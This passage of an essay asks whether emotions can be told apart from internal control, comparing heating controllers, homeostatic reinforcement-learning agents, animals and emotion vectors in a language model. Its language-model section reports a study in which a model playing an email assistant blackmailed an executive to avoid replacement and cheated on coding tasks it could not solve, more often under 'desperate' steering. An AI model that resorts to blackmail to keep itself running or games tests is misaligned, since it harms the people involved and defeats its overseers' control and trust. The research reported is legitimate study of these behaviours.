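where *a*ₖ is how strongly the feature depends on *z*, and *e*ₖ is independent variation. The covariance between any two features *j* and *k* is then *a*ⱼ*a*ₖVar(*z*). It is the same whether the states are spread evenly along the scale or bunched at its ends, provided that the variance of *z* is the same.

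A shortage of intermediate states would be evidence that emotions and motivational states form separate clusters. Researchers would have to look for that shortage in a broad sample that included states that are hard to classify, such as hunger for air, the need for salt and sexual arousal. If they compared only ordinary hunger with fear of predators, they would find a gap because they had left out any states in between.

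They would also need to find a mechanism that explains the gap. The location of neurons does not reliably distinguish emotions from drives. Max Planck Neuroscience reports that the central amygdala of mice, part of a structure best known for its role in fear, contains separate groups of neurons that respond to thirst and to hunger. Such findings suggest another possibility, that fear, anger, hunger and thirst are each natural kinds but "emotion" and "drive" are not.

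Testing whether emotion and motivation lie on a continuum would require comparing several states. Researchers could take drugs that reduce fear in mice and test their effects on aggression, feeding and drinking. If these drugs usually reduce aggression too but don't affect feeding or drinking, the category of emotion helps to predict their effects. If their effects on fear predict their effects on feeding as well as they predict their effects on aggression, grouping fear with anger adds nothing to those predictions.

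## Controllers and learning agents with built-in needs as test cases

Simple machines are a useful check on the four criteria because a designer can list all their internal states, which nobody can do for a mouse. If a heating system meets all four, the criteria can't be enough to identify an emotion. A program that learns to satisfy its own needs is a harder case, because it has more in common with a hungry animal.

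### A heating controller that adds up past errors

A basic thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Many heating controllers also add up past errors, where each error is the target temperature minus the actual one. The summed part of the controller's output is

*u* = *k*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is the error at time step *t* and *k* is a fixed multiplier, the gain.

Suppose the target is 20 °C, the gain is 0.1 and the room stays at 18 °C for five steps. The errors add up to 10, so the output is 1.0. If the room then reaches 20 °C, the error is zero but the output is still 1.0. Engineers want this because the room keeps losing heat, so the heating has to stay on to hold the temperature. The sum works like the leaky integrator that described flies under a shadow, but it has no leak, so it shrinks only when the room rises above 20 °C and the errors become negative.

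The sum scales with the size of the error, so an error of 4 over the same five steps would give an output of 2.0. It also has a sign. A room that has been too warm for a while produces a negative sum, which could turn on the cooling. The sum also persists after the error has gone.

Generalization takes only some extra wiring. If the controller uses the same sum to run the boiler, close the shutters and send the owner a warning, one state has several effects. It also has several causes, such as an open window, a cold night or a broken radiator. In a simple form of carry-over, the earlier cold spell also changes how the controller responds to a new instruction. If the owner now lowers the target to 18 °C, the room is 2 degrees too warm, but the heating stays on while the sum drains away, which would take five steps if the room stayed at 20 °C.

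The sum also passes the perturbation test. If an engineer set it to 10 in a warm room, the boiler, the shutters and the warning would all respond.

A defender of the criteria could object to the entry for valence. The sign of the sum determines whether the system heats or cools, so the system meets the criterion if valence means the direction of behaviour. But it fails if valence means reinforcing value, because the controller can't learn and so no outcome can reinforce what it does. This objection doesn't apply to machines that learn from reward.

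### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. The designer usually decides directly what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the state of the agent's body. Their theory revives the psychologist Clark Hull's idea that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce drives.

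The agent has several internal levels, such as glucose and water, and each has a set point. If *h*ᵢ is a level and *s*ᵢ is its set point, the agent's drive is

*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*),

and the reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive,

*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁.

An outcome that raises the drive therefore produces a negative reward, or punishment. Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* > *m* > 1 because this reproduces several patterns in animal behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, swaps the two letters, so its condition is *m* > *n* > 1.

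With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. The table shows what one unit of food is worth.

| Food deficit | Deficit in a second need | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier agent, and less to an agent that also lacks something else. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between needs in animals. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

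The formula also makes the agent cautious. At a deficit of 4, two units of food give a reward of 12 and four units give 16. Two guaranteed units are therefore better than an even chance of four units or nothing, which gives 8 on average. A fifth unit would take the agent past its set point and reduce the total reward to 15.

Agents of this kind also discount the future, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. For a path that starts at drive *D*₀ and ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

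*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The starting drive is fixed, so an agent gets the most reward by keeping its later drives as low as possible, especially the earliest of them. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then the same goal. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term disappears, so an agent that nearly starved before eating would get as much total reward as one that ate at once. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a more general mathematical problem, so the formula is less arbitrary than it may look.

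### Comparisons with animals

Keramati and Gutkin tested the theory by simulating published experiments and checking whether the same patterns appeared. They did not fit the model to the data statistically.

In one of these experiments, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

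The simulated agents could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. Warming up is punishing by itself because it pushes the temperature above its set point, but it reduces the total deviation when ethanol follows. The agents therefore learned to warm up, and like the rats, they overheated when the ethanol didn't come. Hull's original theory could not explain why an animal would move away from its set point before anything was wrong.

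Another experiment separated the reward of drinking from the relief of thirst. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The animals that could taste the water pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped as they became sated. The others never began pecking it regularly, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

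The model reproduces this result because it uses the taste of water to estimate how much thirst the water will relieve. Keramati and Gutkin set that estimate to zero for water delivered directly to the stomach, so the simulated agents got no reward for using the yellow key and didn't learn to use it. This assumption can explain the behaviour, but the match doesn't test it independently.

To explain why animals eat rich food when they aren't hungry, Keramati and Gutkin also added a bonus *T* to the reward for very palatable food. When the drive is the square of the deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the amount of nutrient in each portion. If *T* is 4 and *K* is 1, for example, the agent behaves as if its set point were two units higher. By adding the bonus, Keramati and Gutkin accept that food can be rewarding for reasons other than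 need, as Berridge's work on taste suggests.

### A simulated animal with legs

These early agents chose from short lists of actions. Later ones use neural networks to control more complicated bodies. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled arena. It needed two nutrients, which it could get from red and blue balls of food, and it died if the level of either moved too far from its set point. Its network set the turning force at each joint twenty times a second.

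The simulated animals learned to walk to food and balance their two needs. Yoshida and colleagues then tested them with food that contained the nutrients in the wrong proportions, so they could not get enough of one without too much of the other. Biologists have described three typical compromises that real animals make in this situation, and the simulated animals reproduced all three.

The compromise depended on the metabolism designed into the body. For instance, when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the agents tended to overeat one by about as much as they underate the other. The reward formula was the same in every version. One learned system can therefore produce different lifelike eating habits in different bodies, but the resemblance to real animals comes from both the body and what the agent learned.

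### Does a learning agent meet the four criteria?

The drive in such an agent clearly varies in degree. Scalability also requires that behaviour change as the drive gets stronger, and the reward formula can be misleading here because reward affects an agent only while it is learning. Once the designer fixes the network's settings, need can influence what the agent does only through its readings of its own body. To test scalability, an experimenter would have to change those readings in a trained agent and see whether it searched harder for food. This would be comparable to stimulating hunger neurons in a well-fed mouse.

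Valence in the sense of reinforcing value is built into the agent, because it learns to do whatever reduces its drive. But hunger has a different value depending on whether the agent is already hungry or has yet to become so. If γ is 0.9 and an agent with a deficit of 4 can eat one unit of food at each step, it can expect discounted rewards totaling about 14.7, whereas a sated agent can expect none. By that measure the hungry agent is better off, much as a hungry animal that smells food is on the positive side of the core affect plane. However, an agent that let itself get hungry, losing one unit at a time, and then ate its way back would end up with a total of about −3.2, so it would do better to avoid getting hungry. These calculations are not evidence about whether the agent feels anything.

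The basic agent does worse on persistence. Its drive depends only on its present internal levels, so the drive disappears as soon as those levels return to their set points. It can outlast an event that used up energy, but not the resulting lack of energy. The same thermometer problem arose for natural hunger.

Some robots have the same limitation. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives each agent a "motivational signal",

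*M* = ξ₁(1 − *b*) + ξ₂*τ*,

where *b* is the charge left in its battery, *τ* is the share of its mission time that has passed, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are weights. The signal changes how the agent learns and makes decisions, an effect that the paper calls "affect-like". If both weights are 0.5, a battery at 20% halfway through the mission gives *M* = 0.65. A full recharge would immediately reduce this to 0.25. The signal has no memory of the shortage, although anything the agent learned during the shortage might last.

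A designer could add persistence with one line of code that gives the agent a slowly fading sum of its past drives as an input. The heating controller already has something similar. It therefore scores higher on this criterion than an agent that learns to walk and feed itself, which suggests that persistence is a poor measure of how close a machine is to having emotions.

The evidence for generalization is mixed. Many events can change an agent's internal levels, but they might all count as one cause, as with hunger. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which fan-out is clearer. The agent uses active inference rather than learning from reward. It chooses actions that it predicts will bring its observations closer to preferred ones, such as a full stomach.

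The agent has to find food and water on a small grid, and it starts to suffocate if it stays in the water. Its readings of its own body are unreliable. In one version, every reading is correct 65% of the time. In another, the reading for whichever need seems most urgent is correct 90% of the time, and the others are correct about 57% of the time. The second version survived 41% of trials, compared with 20% for the first. An agent that instead read its *least* urgent need more accurately did worse than either.

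An urgent need in this agent changes what it senses, how it plans and how fast it learns. When Grimbly and colleagues kept the sharpened reading out of the planning stage, about half the benefit disappeared. The agent also learned about twice as fast how the neglected need behaves over time once it became the focus. These are several effects of one state, though the designers wrote the rule that selects the most urgent need. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*

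A 2026 paper uses a harsher task in which a lack of oxygen is also fatal. Drinking relieves thirst but uses up oxygen, so which need should come first depends on the body's current state.

Carry-over is harder to show. In the table above, thirst as a second need cuts the reward for food from 7 to 4.3, but food and water both serve the agent's built-in needs. A better test would use a task unrelated to either, like the colour choices that experimenters gave stressed bumblebees. An experimenter could train an agent to sort ambiguous images for a separate reward, then lower its energy reading and see whether its choices changed.

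An agent can also balance its needs without one state that covers all of them. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* describes an agent made of subagents, each responsible for one bodily need. This agent satisfied its needs better overall than an undivided agent did. Each subagent might still have a central state, much as hunger and thirst are separate states in a mouse.

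### What the designer supplies and what learning adds

The designer of a homeostatic agent chooses its needs, its set points and the formula for its drive. The drive's degrees and valence come from these choices. Learning adds behaviour that the designer did not specify, such as the four-legged animal's walking.

Anticipation is one of these additions. The heating controller responds to past errors, but the agents in the ethanol simulation responded to an error that had not happened yet. The designers supplied the warming response, though the agents had to learn when to use it.

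Learning can also produce avoidance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. The agents had no information about which states were dangerous. A long run of random steps in one direction is unlikely, and each step away from the set point was punished, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. One agent never went more than 40 units from its set point in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. This is good evidence that the agents learned to avoid extremes, but if a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one would have died.

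Some agents can adapt to new conditions without further training. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave an agent three places to look for food, only one of which had any at a time. At each step the food had a 1% chance of moving. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 when it ate, and the right place provided food 90% of the time. An agent that guessed at random would gain only about 0.036 units per step, so it would starve.

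Yoshida compared a basic agent with one whose network had a memory and a record of its last action. Both networks' settings were fixed during the tests. The agent with memory followed the food when it moved and survived much longer, while the basic agent survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. Unlike the shaken bees, which carried over an internal state, the agent with memory carried over a skill. The food had also moved during training, so the test involved new locations within a familiar task.

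Learning does not supply every kind of motive. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) paired an agent that could reach food with a partner that could not. The first agent could eat the food or pass it on. When its drive included only its own energy, it rarely shared, even when it could see that its partner was starving. It learned to share when the designers added half of the partner's drive to its own.

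In a version with a row of five positions, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and could judge the partner's energy only from an outward display. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could only read the display, about 2,100 when its drive included the partner's estimated need, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both. Yoshida and Man call the displays "emotional expressions", but each is a set of five numbers that a fixed network calculates from the energy level. The agent learned to interpret them and to deliver food, but the designers built in its concern for its partner.

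Almost anything can serve as a need. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. These needs were meant to help the agents solve a puzzle by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some agents could also take an action that reset all their needs to zero without making progress on the puzzle.

Without the reset, 71 of 80 agents learned to solve the puzzle. With it, only 2 of 80 did, even though solving the puzzle would have earned more reward than only resetting. The rewards for relieving needs could never total more than the starting drive of 0.75, and Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the puzzle and found a solution with a higher reward in every one. The strategy with the highest reward was to reset the needs once or twice and then solve the puzzle. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to make every agent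 learn the puzzle.

The agents that failed still chose among their actions almost at random, so they had not learned an efficient habit of resetting their needs either. Their drives had degrees and a sign, as the formula specified, but did little to organize their behavior. To establish that a machine meets the four criteria, an experimenter therefore has to test how it behaves after training, not just read its reward formula.

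## Which criteria could tell emotion from internal control in a machine

According to Anderson and Adolphs, a robot built to cower and cry out on cue has no emotions, however convincing it is, unless a central emotion state causes the display. They compare such a robot to an actor, though they note that the most convincing actors draw on memories to bring back the emotion itself. They also think engineers may one day approximate emotion states in a computer, once researchers understand how brains encode them.

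This excludes mimicry, but not the heating controller, whose running sum of past errors is a central state. That sum may lack whatever makes a central state an *emotion* state. Adolphs suggests looking at how emotions control behaviour. He thinks they do so at a level between reflexes, which are too rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow. He argues that an engineer who wanted that kind of control in a machine would build in the features on his list.

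### Tests a machine could take

The perturbation test is easy to run on a machine, since an engineer can set any internal variable to any value, but it is also easy to pass. Changing the date on a computer, for example, affects its calendar, backups and security checks. In a harder version, the experimenter would check that the effects fit together as a response to one problem, and that equally large changes to other variables don't have the same effects.

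Building a machine state with many causes and many effects is nearly as easy. Adolphs compares octopus camouflage to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a complicated input, such as an image, into a few numbers and then builds a complicated output from them. Those numbers have many causes and effects, but nobody thinks that compressing a photograph produces fear.

The relevant criterion is which inputs the machine groups together. Barking, smoke and a steep drop have little in common as sensor readings, so a machine that responds to all three with one state might be grouping them by the danger they pose, or it might be following a list its designer wrote. An experimenter could check by presenting a danger that isn't on the list and something harmless that resembles a listed danger. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025), which proposes design principles for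 emotion-like control, argues that a system needs such categories to generalize, because raw sensory states rarely repeat exactly.

The heating controller seems to meet even Adolphs's stricter-looking requirement that an emotion be about the environment, because its sum concerns the temperature of a room, which is outside the controller. A defender of the requirement could reply that the room is the controller's equivalent of a body, because the controller keeps the room's temperature steady. Skin roughly marks where an animal's body ends, but a machine's designer can draw that boundary in several places, and whether the machine's state counts as "external" depends on where the designer draws it.

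The criterion of an *evaluated* object is harder for the controller to meet. The controller can't distinguish a cold night from an open window, because it detects only a low temperature in both cases. A suitable test would keep the sensor reading the same but change what it means. For example, a delivery robot could hear the same barking from a dog behind a fence and from a dog beside an open gate. Its state should be stronger at the gate, and if the dog there falls silent, the robot should still avoid the place where the dog was.

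Adolphs and Andler adopt Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt current activity. This idea provides a test of control, which the heating controller fails because it has only one goal and nothing to interrupt. But a robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning when its battery runs low passes, and so does a phone that stops the music for a call.

A stricter test would ask whether the interruption depends on what is at stake. A simple rule is to abandon the current task when

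*pL* > *v*,

where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *v* is the value of finishing the task. If *p* is 0.1 and *L* is 50, the expected loss is 5. That is enough to interrupt a task worth 3, but not one worth 8. A vacuum cleaner with a fixed battery threshold would stop in both cases.

However, a machine that calculated all this slowly would be deliberating, and emotions are supposed to act sooner. Adolphs points out that someone who had to think about what to do about a charging tiger would be eaten. The experimenter should therefore look for a fast process that takes over before slower planning has finished, but that an important enough task can still hold off. Adolphs and Andler call this middle position "semiflexibility" and suggest that it may be the most diagnostic feature of emotions. An emotion responds to few kinds of input at first and to many more after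 learning, lasts a limited time and produces a limited variety of outputs.

Even semiflexible interruption wouldn't exclude urgent drives such as the need for air.

### Emotion vectors in language models

A language model is a program trained to continue text, one piece at a time. Its designers don't give it a variable called "fear", so researchers have to search for one among its activations, the numbers its layers calculate as it processes text.

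The largest search so far is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, conveying the emotion without using the word. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

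*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*,

where *m*ₑ is the average for emotion *e* and *m* is the overall average. After removing some variation that also appeared in neutral text, they had one "emotion vector" for each word. They could measure how strongly a vector was active in new text. They could also "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to its activations while it worked.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, especially just before its reply. Only one digit had changed, so the model must have combined the dose with the rest of the message. The delivery robot would need this kind of evaluation, although the danger here was to the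 user rather than the model.

Steering changed which activities the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read roughly half of the activities raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

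Adding or subtracting emotion vectors also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero, as did adding "calm". Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so valence alone can't explain the effect.

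Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted "desperate" most strongly, and about 70% of the time when they added it most strongly. In some of these runs, the internal change altered the model's behaviour without any sign of desperation in the text, whereas Anderson and Adolphs worried about machines that display an emotion without having the state behind it.

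The "calm" vector affected blackmail, cheating and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which is reasonable evidence of parallel change.

Evidence of interruption is weaker. Adding a large amount of the "angry" vector made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted its planning. This resembles an emotion overriding a plan, but the experimenters had added the anger themselves. A better test would be whether an unexpected event activates a vector that then makes the model drop an unrelated task.

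*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of which components make a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write emotionally. Switching off two to four of the most important neurons in each layer greatly weakened the internal signal for an emotion, and switching off more had little further effect. Adjusting the components directly made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, without any instruction to do so. But the study scored only the emotion in the text, so it identified a mechanism for expressing emotion, which an actor would need even without feeling the emotion.

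*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derived emotion vectors from pictures. Adding one of these vectors made a model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name the other five. The study compared these effects with those of random vectors of the same size, a control that every steering experiment needs. It shows that emotion vectors can come from pictures as well as words, but naming an emotion tests what a model knows about emotions.

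### An emotion concept or an emotion state?

Adolphs distinguishes emotion states from emotion concepts. S.M., the patient without an amygdala, handled snakes without fear, but she could describe what frightens people and how frightened people behave. She had the concept of fear without the state that a snake would normally cause. Adolphs writes that in this respect she had "just what a large language model would also have".

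Several findings support his view of language models. The same vectors were active for the emotions of the user, the assistant and invented characters. A concept of fear has to apply to anyone in this way, unlike a mouse's defensive state, which belongs only to the mouse. Sofroniew and colleagues did find separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker in a conversation, but either set could apply to anyone.

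The vectors also form a map like the one psychologists use for human emotions, with valence and arousal as its main dimensions. This is weak evidence of a state, because Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might find a similar map. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) also notes that emotional structure appears even in simple representations learned from human text.

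But when a system acts by writing, its concept of an emotion can have some of the same effects as an emotional state. A novelist who thinks of a character as desperate will write desperate actions for him, but those actions are fictional. A language model writes the assistant's part in much the same way, except that the assistant's emails are actually sent if someone has connected it to an email account. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call the pattern "functional emotions" and reject the idea that it is "just" role-play.

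The emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reply that the vectors represent what emotion words mean. They ask for evidence that a system interprets situations flexibly and reorganizes its processing in response. When a person is frightened, for example, her attention narrows and her decisions speed up. They don't require a body, and they accept that even a group of people can have an emotion if its members' attention and decisions change together in this way.

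One of their arguments is that a consistent vector for each emotion fits badly with brain research, which finds that activity varies between episodes of the same emotion. This is not a strong objection, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the episodes vary, and the painkiller test showed that the model's response depends on context.

Their argument about processing is better. They say that the model's computation has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention and no lasting shift in how it weighs new information. The structure is indeed fixed, but the weighting isn't. Language models of this type decide how much each earlier piece of text counts by calculating

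softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*),

where *Q* and *K* depend on the current activations and *d* is a constant. Adding an emotion vector in one layer can therefore change what later layers attend to. Whether fear narrows this towards threats is something researchers could measure. They could hide one threatening and one neutral detail in a long document, and check whether steering with "afraid" improves the model's use of the first at the expense of the second. They could treat the amount of reasoning before a decision as a rough measure of its speed.

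Goldenberg and Gross also say that the vectors don't shift the model's motivational state. That is hard to reconcile with the changes in the model's choices and in how often it cheats, since similar changes in a mouse would count as motivational.

Persistence is a further difficulty because the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate detector to find a speaker's lasting emotion, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. On dialogues similar to its training examples, the detector chose among 15 emotions with 39% to 83% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents it responded weakly, often to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples.

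Persistence may not be a fair requirement for a language model, because the model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, while a mouse has no such record. That leaves open whether the model ever carries a state forward. To test this, an experimenter could give the model bad news followed by several neutral sentences, then block it from looking back at the news while keeping the activations it had already calculated for the neutral sentences. Any remaining effect would have to come from those activations.

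S.M.'s case suggests the most direct test of whether the state and the concept are separate. Researchers could look for a component whose removal stops the model from cheating under pressure but leaves it able to explain desperation and write convincing desperate characters. If they found one, the model would have something like a state in addition to the concept. If every intervention that removed either the cheating or these abilities also removed the other, a single mechanism would produce both.

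Hunger would be a useful control. Sofroniew and colleagues say their method could also extract concepts such as hunger and soreness, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status. If steering with a "starving" vector made blackmail as common as steering with the "desperate" vector does, the steering experiments would have identified the influence of human pressures in general, and the objection to the four criteria would apply to language models too.

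None of these experiments tests for feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) separates the question of what a state does, which interventions can answer, from the question of what it is like to be in that state. Asking the model wouldn't help much, because it learned from human descriptions of fear and could describe fear well whether or not it felt anything. LeDoux defines emotions as feelings, so he would not accept any of the tests in this section as evidence of emotion, but Anderson and Adolphs can use them without taking a position on feeling.

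### What a trained state is for

Adolphs and Andler accept that robots could have emotions. But they think a state counts as an emotion partly because of its function, and that its function depends on its history of evolution, learning or engineering. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A chemical burn may look identical to sunburn under a microscope, but it isn't sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it.

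They conclude that if a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person suddenly came into existence, it would have no emotions, even though it would behave exactly like her and claim to be afraid. Nothing in its past could determine what its states were for. They add that the duplicate might soon have emotions once it began to interact with the world, "however brief" that history was.

The example is less fanciful for a trained network, whose weights are a long list of numbers produced by training. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same list. The two networks would give identical results on every test described above, but by Adolphs and Andler's standard only the trained one would start out with states that have a function. An ordinary copy is less of a problem because its weights come from the same training.

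Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler are inconsistent. They want to infer what emotions do from present behaviour, but a state's present effects may differ from the effects that explain its origin. An engineer needs only a network's weights to predict what it will do next.

Adolphs and Andler argue that without a history, we cannot tell a malfunction from normal functioning. A laboratory rat gains nothing by freezing at a tone, but its fear makes sense as a state that protected rats from danger in the past.

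For a language model, this reply gives two answers, depending on which stage of training is considered. During initial training on human text, a representation of desperation was useful because it helped the model predict what desperate people do. Judged by that stage, a "desperate" vector that leads to blackmail is working properly. Developers then trained the model to be a helpful and honest assistant, and the blackmail is a malfunction relative to that later training.

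Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after this later training, and their results suggest that the earlier training matters more. The pattern of vector activity was similar in both versions, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones. The later training mainly made the model's responses to both kinds of prompt gloomier and less excitable. If the earlier training does matter more, the vectors are still largely for modelling characters, which is a reason to call them concepts. They could acquire another function if their effects on the assistant's behaviour earned reward and training strengthened those effects. Researchers could look for this by steering copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

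A state's history can therefore help explain what the state is for, but it doesn't separate emotion from control. The heating controller has a clear history, since an engineer added the running sum to remove lasting errors.

### Excluding the controller but not the fly

The table compares five systems on the remaining tests. "Partly" means that the evidence covers only part of the requirement.

| System | Parallel change | Many causes and effects | Evaluated object | Interrupts other goals |
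|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language model's "desperate" vector | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not shown |
| Fly under a shadow | Not shown | Partly | Not shown | Yes |
| Hungry mouse | Yes | Causes disputed | Partly | When hunger is severe |
| Mouse facing a predator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring both an evaluated object and interruption excludes the heating controller but doesn't clearly exclude the fly, which leaves its food when a shadow passes. Nobody has shown that flies respond differently to the same shadow when its meaning changes, but an experimenter could test this by giving some flies a refuge. The case for the roaming worm is weaker, because its bouts of roaming and staying put may only be two ways of searching for food.

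Even the simple shadow-detecting machine described earlier could pass both tests if it also had the goal of collecting food. The same shadow would make it run or freeze depending on its distance from its nest, and either response would interrupt its food collecting.

Requiring learning would exclude the shadow-detecting machine, because its designer fixed both of its responses. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* sets this requirement by adopting Rolls's view that an emotion must be an intervening state that allows flexible, learned action. But the requirement might also exclude the fly. Flies can learn that an odour signals danger, but it is uncertain whether insects can learn an arbitrary new action to escape it. A learning agent could meet the requirement more easily than the fly, because it learns whatever actions bring reward. If its designers added a predator to its simulated world,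 it could learn to drop its food and flee.
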